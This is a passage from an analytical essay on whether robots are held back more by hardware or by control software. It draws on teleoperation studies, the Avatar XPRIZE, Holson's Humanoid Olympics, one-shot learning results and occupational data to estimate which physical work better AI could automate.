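A wheeled base solves the problem more simply because it stays upright without power. It is also cheaper to make and uses no energy to hold the robot up, but it can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. Hurst, who owns a stake in Agility, argues that legs can be more stable than wheels because a robot can quickly put a foot where it needs support. Legs also let a tall robot work in narrow spaces. He is right about a robot that gets shoved, but a robot that loses power can't move its feet to catch itself.

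Legs are therefore optional for robots in a new factory with flat floors. They are harder to avoid in older buildings, where much of the repair work is done.

### Is strength just ordinary engineering?

Binder thinks the weakness and fragility of today's humanoids look more like product choices than physical limits. Their makers design them for homes, where safety matters more than strength. Sealed industrial arms already survive in foundries, and he thinks building stronger, tougher bodies for other work is ordinary engineering. A mobile robot could also clamp itself to something to push harder, just as a person can push about three times as hard when braced against a wall.

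A 2,300 kg payload is weak evidence for this, because an arm that strong is far too heavy to carry up a ladder. The KAIST arm, which Kim and colleagues built with electric motors and gears, is better evidence. It weighs 8.9 kg, yet it lifted 20 kg for a minute and moved 5 kg continuously for 25 minutes. It also swung its end at 20.6 m/s, about 30% faster than an average person, and drove ten nails with no visible damage. However, it has no hand, followed pre-planned movements, and struck only 70 hammer blows, far fewer than a carpenter strikes in a year.

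Hurst starts from the opposite position, writing that AI is "trapped behind the physics of the hardware" and that no software will give precise but stiff machines the soft, force-sensitive touch that people have. Yet most of the hardware he expects is familiar. He predicts better electric motors, smoother and tougher gearboxes, and tendons that owners replace when they wear out. He thinks artificial muscles are still far away, but he expects motors with much higher torque for their weight, perhaps using new magnetic materials. Such a material might count as a hardware leap. Otherwise, his predictions fit Binder's view that robots need a lot of engineering but few new kinds of component.

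## What can a skilled operator do with existing robots?

Teleoperation puts a person in control of a robot without changing its hardware, so it comes closest to testing what excellent software could do with the same machine. It also tests whether the whole robot could do a job such as replacing a broken light switch, which figures for torque, grip and battery life don't show.

### What an operator's success proves

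Teleoperation gives only a lower bound on what a robot's body can do, since clumsy controls, delayed video or too little practice can make an operator fail at a task the robot is physically capable of. A success also shows only that the robot can do the task under similar conditions. If an operator slowly unloads sturdy plates from a dishwasher, the robot may still be unable to unload delicate ones quickly.

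A success can also be misleading if the operator knows things that the robot can't sense. Someone standing next to a robot can judge distances with her own eyes, so her success shows that its arms and fingers are good enough but not that its cameras are. In the strictest tests, the operator sits in another room and everything she knows about the task comes through the robot.

### The reply to Wiseman

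In the Inference essay, Wiseman imagines automated researchers developing better robot software, and expects a shortage of training data to hold them back. The commenter who brought up teleoperation asks why the AI wouldn't skip this research and drive the robots itself, as people learn to do within hours. People have no training data for an unfamiliar robot either, but they already know how objects behave.

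To answer this, Wiseman would have to explain why such a powerful AI would learn more slowly than a person, or name tasks that skilled operators fail at because of the robot's body. His figures on weak grips and sparse touch sensors suggest that such tasks exist, but they are hardware specifications and don't identify any.

The commenter offers little evidence, though. They admit they have no expertise in teleoperated hardware and rely partly on their memory of a video, perhaps more than ten years old, of a teleoperated robot tidying a messy house. One contributor to the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* takes a similar argument further, expecting billions of robots within a few years if cheap software could drive a robot exactly as well as a person can. That would also require durable robots and enough factories, and teleoperation doesn't test either.

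Driving a robot from another room is remote work, so an AGI that could do essentially all remote work could drive robots by definition. Binder accepts that someone could define AGI more narrowly, to include programming and paperwork but not operating machines. He doubts that AI will develop that way, because he thinks a system that had mastered all other remote work would have the skills to learn to operate most machines. Human operators can't settle whether an AI would learn this, but they can show what existing robots are capable of under skilled control.

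### Jobs that people already do from a distance

People have operated machines remotely for decades. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) lists uses in underwater construction, nuclear plants, mining, power-line maintenance and bomb disposal. It explains that people stayed at the controls because robots couldn't match human planning or adapt to unfamiliar surroundings.

Some of these machines are strong. Several of the commercial arms the National Research Council describes, including one from International Submarine Engineering, are hydraulic because hydraulic actuators provide the most force for their size. Engineers have also fitted excavators with remote hand controls. But a hydraulic arm needs a supply of pressurised fluid, which makes it harder to install and maintain than an electric one.

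This long record shows that the machines can do useful work, but it is weaker evidence about speed and cost, because companies mostly use them where a person would be in danger or couldn't go at all. A robot that takes all day to turn a valve on the seabed may still be worth having, but a workshop would use a mechanic instead.

Surgical robots are better evidence of dexterity, because surgeons use them on patients they could also reach with their own hands. Surgeons may still work more slowly through a robot. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moving an eye-surgery instrument took a median of 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control on their fourth attempt.

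The instrument followed a path about a quarter shorter under remote control, but the operators moved at about a quarter of the speed and broke the task into 3.5 times as many separate movements. The time difference shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so four attempts are too few to show how fast a practised operator would be.

### The Avatar XPRIZE finals

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE was a $10 million contest for robots that let a person see, feel and act somewhere else. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) describes the November 2022 finals in California. Seventeen teams brought robots, which were operated by judges rather than team members. Each judge had 45 minutes to learn the controls and then 25 minutes to complete ten tasks on a mock planet. The judges sat in a separate room and could see and feel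 the course only through the robot.

The first three tasks involved only driving and talking. The table shows how many times the best 12 teams completed each of the other tasks in 24 runs, two per team. The counts are calculated from the completion rates that Behnke and colleagues give.

| Task | Runs that completed it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Work a switch that opens a door | 24 |
| Go through the door and cross to the next area | 23 |
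| Tell a full canister from empty ones by weight | 19 |
| Put the canister into a slot | 17 |
| Drive along a narrow path | 15 |
| Use a power drill to remove a door | 10 |
| Find a rough stone by feel, without seeing it, and take it out | 6 |

The drop towards the end makes the last tasks look harder than they were. A run ended as soon as the robot failed a task (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*). Only 15 runs reached the drill, and 10 of them used it successfully. Six of those 10 then found the stone. Some of the other runs failed because time ran out.

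The stone task matters most for the argument about hardware because it is done by feel, and Binder thinks work by feel will be hardest to automate. The two fastest robots had microphones in their fingers, which picked up vibrations and passed them to the operator's hand. Microphones are cheap and familiar, so this task did not need a new kind of robot skin. But telling a rough stone from a smooth one is much easier than plugging in a connector behind a panel.

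The winning team, NimbRo, completed the course in 5 minutes 50 seconds, an average of 35 seconds per task. Behnke and colleagues think a person would not have been much faster, though Behnke's own laboratory built the robot. The three other teams that finished took between about 11 and 25 minutes. The runner-up, Pollen Robotics, also got full marks using three-fingered grippers and ordinary virtual-reality controllers instead of NimbRo's human-like hands and sensing gloves, so these tasks didn't require anything close to a human hand.

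But the robots were unreliable. In 32% of test runs, they took a long time to start moving. Network trouble caused the most failures, and cables also came loose and software froze. Most of these faults have nothing to do with how strong or dexterous a robot is.

Hauser and colleagues report that the teams also had five months to adapt their robots to sample objects very similar to those in the finals. The judges had a much harder time preparing, and the teams learned which judge would drive their robot only an hour before the run, according to *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023). The finals therefore show that a novice can quickly learn to drive a robot, but they are weaker evidence of whether the robot can handle a job that nobody has prepared it for.

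### The same tasks by hand and by robot

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares human hands with teleoperated robot arms more directly. People did ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water, opening a box and scooping rice, with their own hands and through a pair of robot arms, repeating each task 40 times with each method. The robot had a two-fingered gripper for four of the tasks and a five-fingered hand for the rest.

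Zhou and colleagues tested four kinds of remote control. One used virtual reality, and in the other three the operator moved a small model arm and the robot copied it. The table shows the sum of the average times for all ten tasks, counting only successful attempts.

| Method | Time for all ten tasks | Compared with bare hands | Failures in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 seconds | – | 3 |
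| Virtual reality | 1,465 seconds | 10.7 times as long | 91 |
| Model arm | 1,090 seconds | 8.0 times as long | 72 |
| Model arm with force feedback | 990 seconds | 7.2 times as long | 40 |
| Model arm with learned assistance | 844 seconds | 6.2 times as long | 6 |

The robot's body stayed the same throughout, so better controls account for the drop from 91 failures to 6. The robot failed almost a quarter of the time with the virtual-reality controls, and its hands might have been blamed if no other controls had been tested. The learned assistance is software trained on 500 recordings of people doing these tasks through the robot. When it estimates that a movement is likely to end in failure, it makes the model arm resist that movement and nudges the operator towards a safer one.

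With this help, operators succeeded in all 40 attempts at five of the tasks. That still leaves a lot of doubt about reliability. When nothing has gone wrong yet, a common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts

After 40 successes, the robot could still be failing 7.5% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

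The robot also still took 6.2 times as long as a person. If it ran for 20 hours a day at this pace, it would do what a person does in 3.2 hours, or 40% of an eight-hour shift. Better controls had already cut the time operators needed with virtual reality by 42%, so at least that much of the delay didn't come from the robot's body. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining delay comes from the body.

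The times for bare hands may make the robot look better than it is. In Zhou and colleagues' results, a person takes 19 seconds to pick up a spoon, which is strangely slow. Researchers sometimes slow the human down on purpose. *TeleDex* (2026), which covers tasks such as pressing piano keys in order and opening an egg container through a robot hand, compares the robot with a person working at the pace of someone giving a demonstration. A worker in a hurry would be further ahead of the robot.

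### The same operator with a better gripper

Better controls can't make up for every weakness in a robot's body. In *Belt-Finger* (2026), people drove robots with two grippers, one with ordinary parallel fingers and one with soft belts along its fingers that could turn an object without letting go of it. To turn a pen with the parallel fingers, an operator has to swing the robot's whole arm around it, sometimes into positions from which the arm can't move freely.

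On ten tasks, operators always succeeded with the motor-driven belts but failed half the time with parallel fingers. The belts' designers ran this test, so the tasks may suit their gripper. The result still supports Wiseman's view that perfect software wouldn't be enough for some robots, because a skilled operator can't make a gripper do what its fingers don't allow. But the improvement came from arranging familiar parts in a better way, which is what Binder expects engineers to do.

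### Remotely driven robots in the home

Household robots have done a wider range of tasks, but in less careful tests. In a Wall Street Journal trial that Binder mentions, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used 1X's humanoid, NEO, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. An early version of NEO cooked a steak dinner in the same way. HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes Alfie, a robot that mopped a customer's floor, wiped surfaces and put small detergent pods into a dishwasher with its rubber grippers.

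Remote control makes such videos poor evidence about a robot's software. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* acknowledges that people were controlling the robots in most videos in one of the company's series. This doesn't weaken Binder's argument, which depends only on what the robot's body can do. If a robot can fold one shirt under human control, its body can presumably fold other shirts too.

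But the makers choose which videos to publish, and a viewer can't count the failed attempts. Short videos also hide problems that build up over time, such as the overheating that stopped one teleoperated humanoid after 5 to 10 minutes. Above all, the robots do light work. Binder himself notes that household humanoids haven't been shown digging or using power tools.

### People who work with a hook

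Many of these operators had only minutes or months of practice. People who have lost a hand may use the same simple gripper for decades, so they show what a skilled operator can eventually do with one. A common choice is the split hook that Binder cites, which the user controls through a cable worked by the opposite shoulder.

Godfrey, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The SoftHand Pro*, tested nine people who had lost a hand below the elbow, including five who normally used a hook. One part of the standard Jebsen Taylor hand-function test times people moving small everyday objects. The hook users took 28 to 76 seconds, and four of the five finished within 41. People with natural hands take about 6 seconds, according to *Initial Clinical Evaluation of the Modular Prosthetic Limb*. So the hook users took about 5 to 13 times as long, which is similar to the slowdown in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

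People do this test with one hand at a time, so the hook users couldn't rely on their natural hand. But they could still feel the pull of the cable, which gives an indirect sense of how hard the hook is gripping (*Upper limb prostheses*).

In another test, people had one minute to move small blocks over a partition. Those with cable-driven prostheses moved between 23 and 45 blocks. Three people with motorised hands controlled by electrical signals from their muscles moved 7, 10 and 17. Only one of these three finished the small-objects test within its two-minute limit.

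One man did even worse with a more dexterous experimental arm than with his usual motorised prosthesis. He needed 46 seconds for all seven Jebsen Taylor tasks with his natural hand and 130 seconds with his usual prosthesis. With the experimental arm, he failed two of the tasks, and his total was 511 seconds even with each failure counted as only two minutes. He found it hard to bring the fingers together precisely, and couldn't control the arm well enough to benefit from its extra dexterity. Poor control could also make a robot hand look much less capable than it is.

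Hooks are bad at some things. Godfrey and colleagues also gave their nine volunteers a soft motorised hand with 19 joints and a single motor. After six to eight hours of training, they were better with it than with their own prostheses at buttoning a shirt and using a phone, but slower at picking up small objects, by a median of 70 seconds. No gripper was best at everything, which suggests that a robot with interchangeable tools could do more than one with a fixed hand.

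Some people never become proficient with a hook, and about a quarter of users give up on cable-driven prostheses. Shoulder pain from the harness, one of the reasons, wouldn't affect a robot, but slowness would. A robot that could complete every step of wiring a control panel, but only as slowly as a hook user, would take about a week to do a day's work.

### Poor controls and easy jobs

Operators often have to work with very little sense of touch. In the XPRIZE semifinals, judges rated 12 aspects of driving the robots, such as how well they could see, hear and move. The best 20 teams earned only 54% of the available points for touch and force feedback, by far the lowest score of the 12. Video also reaches operators with a delay. Hauser and colleagues note that Wi-Fi and video streaming cause much more of this delay than distance does, even over 100 km. An AI running on the robot could avoid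 most of this delay.

Force feedback can also cause instability. According to the National Research Council's review, a robot, a set of controls and a person may each be stable alone but become unstable when connected. The robot's push moves the controls and the operator's hand, which makes the robot push again. An AI could read the robot's force sensors directly, without handheld controls. For these reasons, an AI as clever as a human operator should be able to do more with the same robot.

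But most of the jobs in these tests are easy. The arms that Zhou and colleagues used can lift at most 3.5 kg each, and NimbRo's can lift 3 kg. Subsea arms and excavators are far stronger, but they don't have to do fine work such as threading a cable through a crowded cabinet. Few of the tests require strength and fine control at the same time. The XPRIZE drill task is one that does, and a third of the runs that reached it failed.

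The shortage of forceful tasks matters more for repairs, where a robot has to carry its tools into places designed for people, than for factories, where Binder would bolt tools to strong arms. A better test would have an experienced electrician control one robot for several months, with good force feedback and a list of repairs that the robot's maker hadn't chosen. If she could do those repairs, Wiseman's case for a hardware leap would be much weaker. Any jobs she kept failing at, even as her controls improved, would be the most likely to need new hardware.

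## How much of today's failure comes from software and data?

If a robot can do a task when a person operates it but not by itself, the difference must come from control. Most control policies now learn from examples. A policy can fail because its learning method is poor, it was trained on too few examples, or the examples leave out something the task depends on.

### Three ways to train a robot

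The most direct method is demonstration. Brooks quotes a description of it by Benjie Holson, a roboticist who worked with him at Robust AI. An operator guides the robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, then repeats it hundreds of times. Engineers train a neural network on the recordings until it can predict the operator's next movement from what the robot senses. The network then controls the robot. Small errors can build up, because a wrong movement may put the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated.

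Developers now usually start with a network already trained on text and images, then train it on many robot tasks before teaching it a particular one. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that such a network has already learned what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it.

In simulation, a policy learns by trial and error and can practise thousands of times faster than in reality, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. This works well for running and backflips, but much less well for handling objects, because small errors in the simulated friction or softness can make a policy fail on a real robot. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything".

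Video of people at work is plentiful, but it doesn't record the exact movements of their joints or the forces they use. Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot model announced in November 2026, learns more from video by predicting both what the camera will see over the next few seconds and the movements that would make it happen. Some companies also record people using handheld grippers, which produces data closer to a robot's own without needing a robot.

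The ratings in the table come from Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, which describes the company's robot model. The hours come from Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

| Source of data | Similarity to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more | Hours used for GR00T 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of robots | High | Low | Low | 23,500 |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 10,184 |
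| Video from workers' head cameras | Low | High | High | 402,730 |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High | – |

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind chatbots. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explains that he estimated the amount of text on the internet and calculated how long one person would take to read it. At 240 words a minute, without breaks, that would be:

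100,000 years × 525,600 minutes a year × 240 words ≈ 12.6 trillion words

The same period contains 876 million hours. Nvidia's data for GR00T 2 come to about 436,000 hours, or 50 years. The Robot Report puts the dataset of Generalist AI, another robotics company, at half a million hours, or 57 years.

Goldberg points out that an eight-hour shift of remote control adds only eight hours of data. If operators worked 2,000 hours a year, closing the gap would take 438,000 operator-years, and at $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion. Skild AI spends three dollars on checking data for every dollar it spends on collecting them. At that ratio, collection and checking together would cost about $70 billion.

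Robots that already do useful work could collect data more cheaply. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell, then letting it learn on the job, as Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters do. A million robots working 20 hours a day would record 876 million hours in 44 days, while the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 would take seven and a half years at the same pace. However, a million hours of parcel sorting would teach a robot little about wiring a building.

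The 100,000 years are also a poor measure of how much data robots need, because an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects don't teach the same amount. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had in training. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience by that age, a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia used. Evolution gave the child a head start, but a better learning method might still need far less data than today's methods do. Wiseman's thought experiment already assumes that robots have the best possible method, so the present shortage of data doesn't support his case for a hardware leap.

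### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks, most of which an eight-year-old could do. He chose tasks he thought robots could not learn through the usual training by demonstration. In his view, operators giving the demonstrations could not feel forces at the robot's wrists or sense touch, and they could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. He also thought the method was accurate only to 1 to 3 cm. He expected it to take a year to 18 months for robots to manage the hardest tasks.

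Three and a half months later, the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence had done 10 of them. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's robots using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door. The robots also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool the rules didn't allow. Scientific American counts 11 because it includes the orange.

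The company trained its existing model further on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, the company used 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

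If each failure means starting again, a robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs an average of 1.9 attempts per success. A job that takes a person one minute would then take the robot 8 to 19 minutes. In a 20-hour day, the robot would do what a person does in 1 to 2.5 hours, not counting time to clean up after the failures.

The results are better evidence about hardware than about productivity. Holson had expected that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force feedback, and that handling keys and socks would need hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors.

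They judged force by sight, using a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, that shows the rubber on the fingertips and the object between them changing shape. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can see the knife bend and the bread squash. Holson told Scientific American that this works "way better than I expected". His mistake is a reason to be cautious about Wiseman's comparisons of robot hands with human ones, because a robot may not need the parts that a person uses for the same job. But bread is soft and in plain view. Judging force with a wrist camera would be harder with a stiff metal connector, which hardly bends, especially if the hand or a panel blocked the view.

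### The harder challenges of 2026

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several demand more from a robot's body, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, using an ordinary hammer to drive a nail flush, and pulling a fitted sheet onto a bed. Others involve more steps, such as taking the rubbish from a bin in the house to the kerb. A robot is allowed ten times as long as a person, or 46 minutes, to put on a duvet cover. Holson also tightened the standard for cleaning after commenters complained that robots were waving a sponge around without removing much. A robot now has to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

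By about the start of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Humanoids that broke sports records in August struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Nvidia's tests in November included lighting matches, but none of the tasks that Infobae lists from those tests is on Holson's second list.

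It is hard to tell from this whether the robots lack strength or skill. The KAIST arm's hammering showed that an electric arm can swing hard and fast enough. But the KAIST arm had no hand, and a robot using an ordinary hammer has to keep hold of the handle through every blow. Companies may also not have tried very hard to win a medal from a blogger.

### Learning from one demonstration

Teaching a robot a whole trade would be slow if each task took eight hours of practice. In August 2026, two companies claimed that their models could learn a task from one demonstration. The developer adds the demonstration to the model's short-term memory, like an example in a chatbot prompt, and the model tries the task without further training. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, explains that a demonstration could work better than a spoken instruction such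 as "put away the groceries" because it also shows where the milk goes.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, with demonstrations lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The model could chain two demonstrations, unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money, and generate the movements in between. It could follow some demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although it had never trained on simulated data.

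Skild AI's S1 attempted longer tasks, including potting a plant, cooking pancakes and making coffee. The company says S1 had not trained on any of them. The robot first tried to pot the plant 11 minutes after recording began. When researchers gave a similar model written instructions instead of a video, its success rate on unfamiliar tasks fell from 66% to 9%.

| Model | Success with one demonstration | Success with more data | What the figures measure |
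|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's GEN-1.5 | 59% | 83% with about 50 demonstrations | Short, simple tasks |
| Skild's S1 | 66% | 86% for a conventional policy with 2,000 | Single steps, with people stepping in after failures |
| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | 71% | 95% with five | Tasks chosen because they passed 80% after five |

The figures aren't comparable, and each company tested its own model. S1's success rate is for one step of a task, and some of the tasks have dozens. Without human help, if each step succeeded 66% of the time independently of the others:

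chance of completing 10 steps = 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

A robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.6% of the time to complete a 24-step task in nine attempts out of ten. Nvidia's 95% also overstates the model's performance, because the company left out tasks on which the model did badly after five demonstrations. Even so, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 chosen tasks at least once with no demonstration, and the five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total.

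In a remark quoted by Skild AI, Nvidia's head of robotics, Jim Fan, says it matters how much the test differs from the training. A model that has opened hundreds of kinds of jars has little to learn from a demonstration with a new kind. Skild has also not yet scaled S1 to humanoids, according to The Robot Report. But if Skild's claims hold up, a new task will need minutes of data instead of hours, and most of the data shortage will be in the general training that comes first.

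### Has anyone recorded the right signals?

If Brooks is right about touch, even unlimited data of the present kind would not be enough. Speech, image and language models were trained on material that people had made for other people. Telephone engineers had worked out how far they could compress a voice before the listener stopped understanding it, and pictures and writing had to make sense to someone somewhere else or at a later time.

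So before any network learned from these recordings, people had confirmed that the recordings kept what mattered. No such check exists for touch, because nobody can play back the feeling of a screw catching in its thread for another person to judge. Biologists have found 15 families of touch-related nerve cells in the hand, but engineers don't know which of these cells' signals a robot needs.

If Brooks is right, a hardware gap causes the data gap. Without good sensors, robots can't record touch, and a policy can't learn to use a signal that its training data don't contain. Better software wouldn't help until someone built the sensors and collected new data with them.

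He wrote this in September 2025, before the results from Physical Intelligence, which show that a camera can supply some of the missing information about force, at least where something visibly bends. Nvidia's match-lighting is a bigger problem for his argument, because he used that task to argue that robots would need better touch sensing than anyone had built, and GR00T 2 doesn't use touch data. The result comes from Nvidia itself and doesn't show that a robot can light matches reliably all day. Still, his argument now applies best to work that a camera can't see. Training the same robot on such work with and without touch signals would test the argument directly.

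Brooks also criticizes the software because most policies choose each movement from what the robot senses at that moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Better AI could fix this without new sensors. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

### How fragile robots slow down learning

Hardware also limits how fast researchers can collect data. An early Unitree G1 had to cool for at least 30 minutes after every five minutes of work, so an operator would have collected less than 70 minutes of data in an eight-hour day. At that rate, collecting the eight hours of data that Physical Intelligence used for the sock would have taken a week. The improved G1 can work for 15 minutes for every 10 of rest, which would cut the time to less than two days.

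A hand that wears out after 10,000 grasps may not last long enough to learn a difficult task by trial and error. Touch sensors are also much more expensive and delicate than cameras, Holson told Scientific American. That gives a company with a large robot fleet a good reason to leave them out, and a fleet without them collects no data on touch, however many hours it works.

Collecting data with handheld grippers avoids some of these delays, such as robots overheating after five minutes, because people move the grippers. But the data suit a robot with a similar gripper better than one with a 20-joint hand. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a thesis supervised by Goldberg, describes robot data as tied to specific hardware and surroundings. Changing a robot's hand or touch sensors can therefore make it perform worse at first.

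### Which failures belong to the body?

A robot's hardware is clearly at fault when no movement it can make would do the job. That was true of two of Holson's first 15 tasks. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. Neither problem requires a new kind of component. The company plans a narrower gripper, and in April 2026 a Chinese competitor, Xingdong Era, claimed that its robot had peeled an orange by hand (GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026)). The robot took 1 minute 47 seconds, according to BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with the tool.

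Control is clearly at fault when changing only the software or data makes the same robot succeed. Physical Intelligence also tried the tasks with a model trained on images and text but not on other robot tasks. It completed none of them and got only 9% of the way on average. Holson expects even the successful policies might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and he says each step towards handling more variety seems to take ten times as much data. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that needed five minutes of training for every new product it had to pick up.

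Other failures are harder to attribute to hardware or software alone. GR00T 2 sometimes fails to detect that a screw is only half turned. A touch sensor might have detected that the screw was still loose, but a better policy might have done so from the gap under its head, or by trying to turn it again and measuring the load on the motor. Since better hardware or better software could fix the problem, it makes little sense to ask which caused it. In another of Nvidia's tests, a humanoid had to wipe up liquid with a towel under its foot, and it succeeded less than half the time. It may have balanced badly or been unable to sense how hard it was pressing.

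Most of today's failures on household tasks in plain view seem to come from control, since the robot's body made only two of Holson's 15 tasks impossible. That proportion may not hold for an electrician's work, which takes more force and is more often out of sight.

A more exact division would require a human operator to attempt the same tasks with the same robot. If she succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the policy succeeded in 52, better control could prevent at least 38 of the policy's 48 failures. The other 10 might come from the robot's body, her mistakes, or the clumsy controls she used.

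## Which physical tasks would better AI alone leave undone?

Household chores, such as turning a sock inside out, are an odd sample of the work that matters to forecasts of explosive growth. A better list would start from the jobs that produce machines, buildings and electricity. Binder has compiled such a list and sorted the tasks by the physical abilities they require.

### The jobs behind an economy of machines

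He takes the jobs from his input-output model of a fully automated economy, from the first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish, so teachers and lawyers drop out of the workforce. Researchers do too, because the economy only makes more of what people already know how to make. Most of the remaining occupations are trades in heavy industry.

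Binder uses O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to see what people in those trades do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which measures how far AI could affect different jobs, counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairings in a recent version of the database. O*NET links each task to a broader "detailed work activity". Binder weights these activities by the number of people who perform them, then classifies them by what it would take to automate them.

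One job can fall into several of his classes. O*NET's list of production tasks includes reading gauges, starting pumps and telling other workers to adjust a machine. Reading a gauge requires only perception, and an AI could give the instructions remotely, but adjusting the machine may require hands.

| What the work requires | Share of labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the work is no longer needed | About 53% | AI that handles records, paperwork and coordination |
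| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones or four-legged robots |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robots with arms, tools or hands |

The vehicles and machines in the second row already have the hardware they need. Waymo's taxis drive themselves in more than ten US cities, mines use driverless trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar, and Built Robotics runs autonomous excavators and pile-drivers. These systems work only under limited conditions. Waymo, for example, has to map each new city and adapt its software. Binder expects AGI to remove these limits, because people need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines.

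The dispute about hardware is therefore mainly about the last row. Factory jobs make up half of this manual work (about 16.5% of all labour), outdoor jobs such as construction 32% (about 10.5%), and maintenance and repair 18% (about 6%). The boundaries are rough, because factory workers also fix machines and mechanics do a lot of routine servicing.

### Tending a machine

A worker who tends a metal-cutting machine tool takes a rough casting from a bin, clamps it in place and starts the machine. When it finishes, she brushes away the shavings, takes out the part, measures it and puts it on a pallet.

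A robot arm has more than enough strength and precision to load and unload the machine, and a gauge can measure the part. Picking castings from a jumbled bin used to be too variable a task for an arm that could only repeat programmed motions. But Epoch AI reports that warehouse robots now pick thousands of kinds of objects reliably, in surroundings designed for the robots. The factory could also avoid the problem by delivering its castings in trays.

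The remaining work is mostly dealing with the unexpected, such as a tangle of shavings or a casting that sits crookedly in the clamp. If the machine makes one part a minute and 99.9% of cycles run correctly, about 1.2 will go wrong in a 20-hour day. At present an engineer has to foresee such faults and program a response, and setting up an arm costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could detect a fault and work out a response could use the same arm for far more jobs.

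Assembly is harder, but specialised machines already do many of the skilled parts. Automatic screwdrivers detect a crooked screw from changes in its resistance to turning. Other machines wrap tape at a set tension or join wires by ultrasonic welding. People still feed these machines and position the parts, but Binder thinks existing grippers can do this because it needs only coarse handling.

### Fitting a pipe

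To lay pipes under a new factory, a crew digs a trench, lowers the pipes in, lines up their ends, joins them, tests for leaks and fills in the trench. Autonomous machines can already dig trenches, and self-propelled machines can join plastic pipes by melting their ends together. A leak test needs little more than a pump and a pressure gauge.

People still do much of the work between these steps, such as guiding a hanging pipe into position. No off-the-shelf robot does this, and Binder's explanation is that no controller is clever enough to make one useful. He suggests mounting arms on something like a small demolition robot or, for work high up, replacing the basket of a boom lift with arms. The arms would have to withstand mud and rain. Builders could also use fittings designed for machines to push together, as subsea construction does.

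The pieces of this plan exist, but Binder hasn't shown that anyone has combined them into a machine that can lay pipe. Work inside the finished building is harder still. A pipe may have to pass between ducts and beams that aren't quite where the drawings show them, so the fitter has to cut it to length and work it into place. Binder therefore groups interior fitting with repairs.

### Replacing a part in a cabinet

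Suppose a control unit fails inside an electrical cabinet in an older plant. The table goes through the repair, assuming that the power is off and that AI can already recognise what it sees and plan what to do.

| Step | What present machines can do | What redesign could avoid | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Read instruments and compare likely causes | Units can report their own faults | Little |
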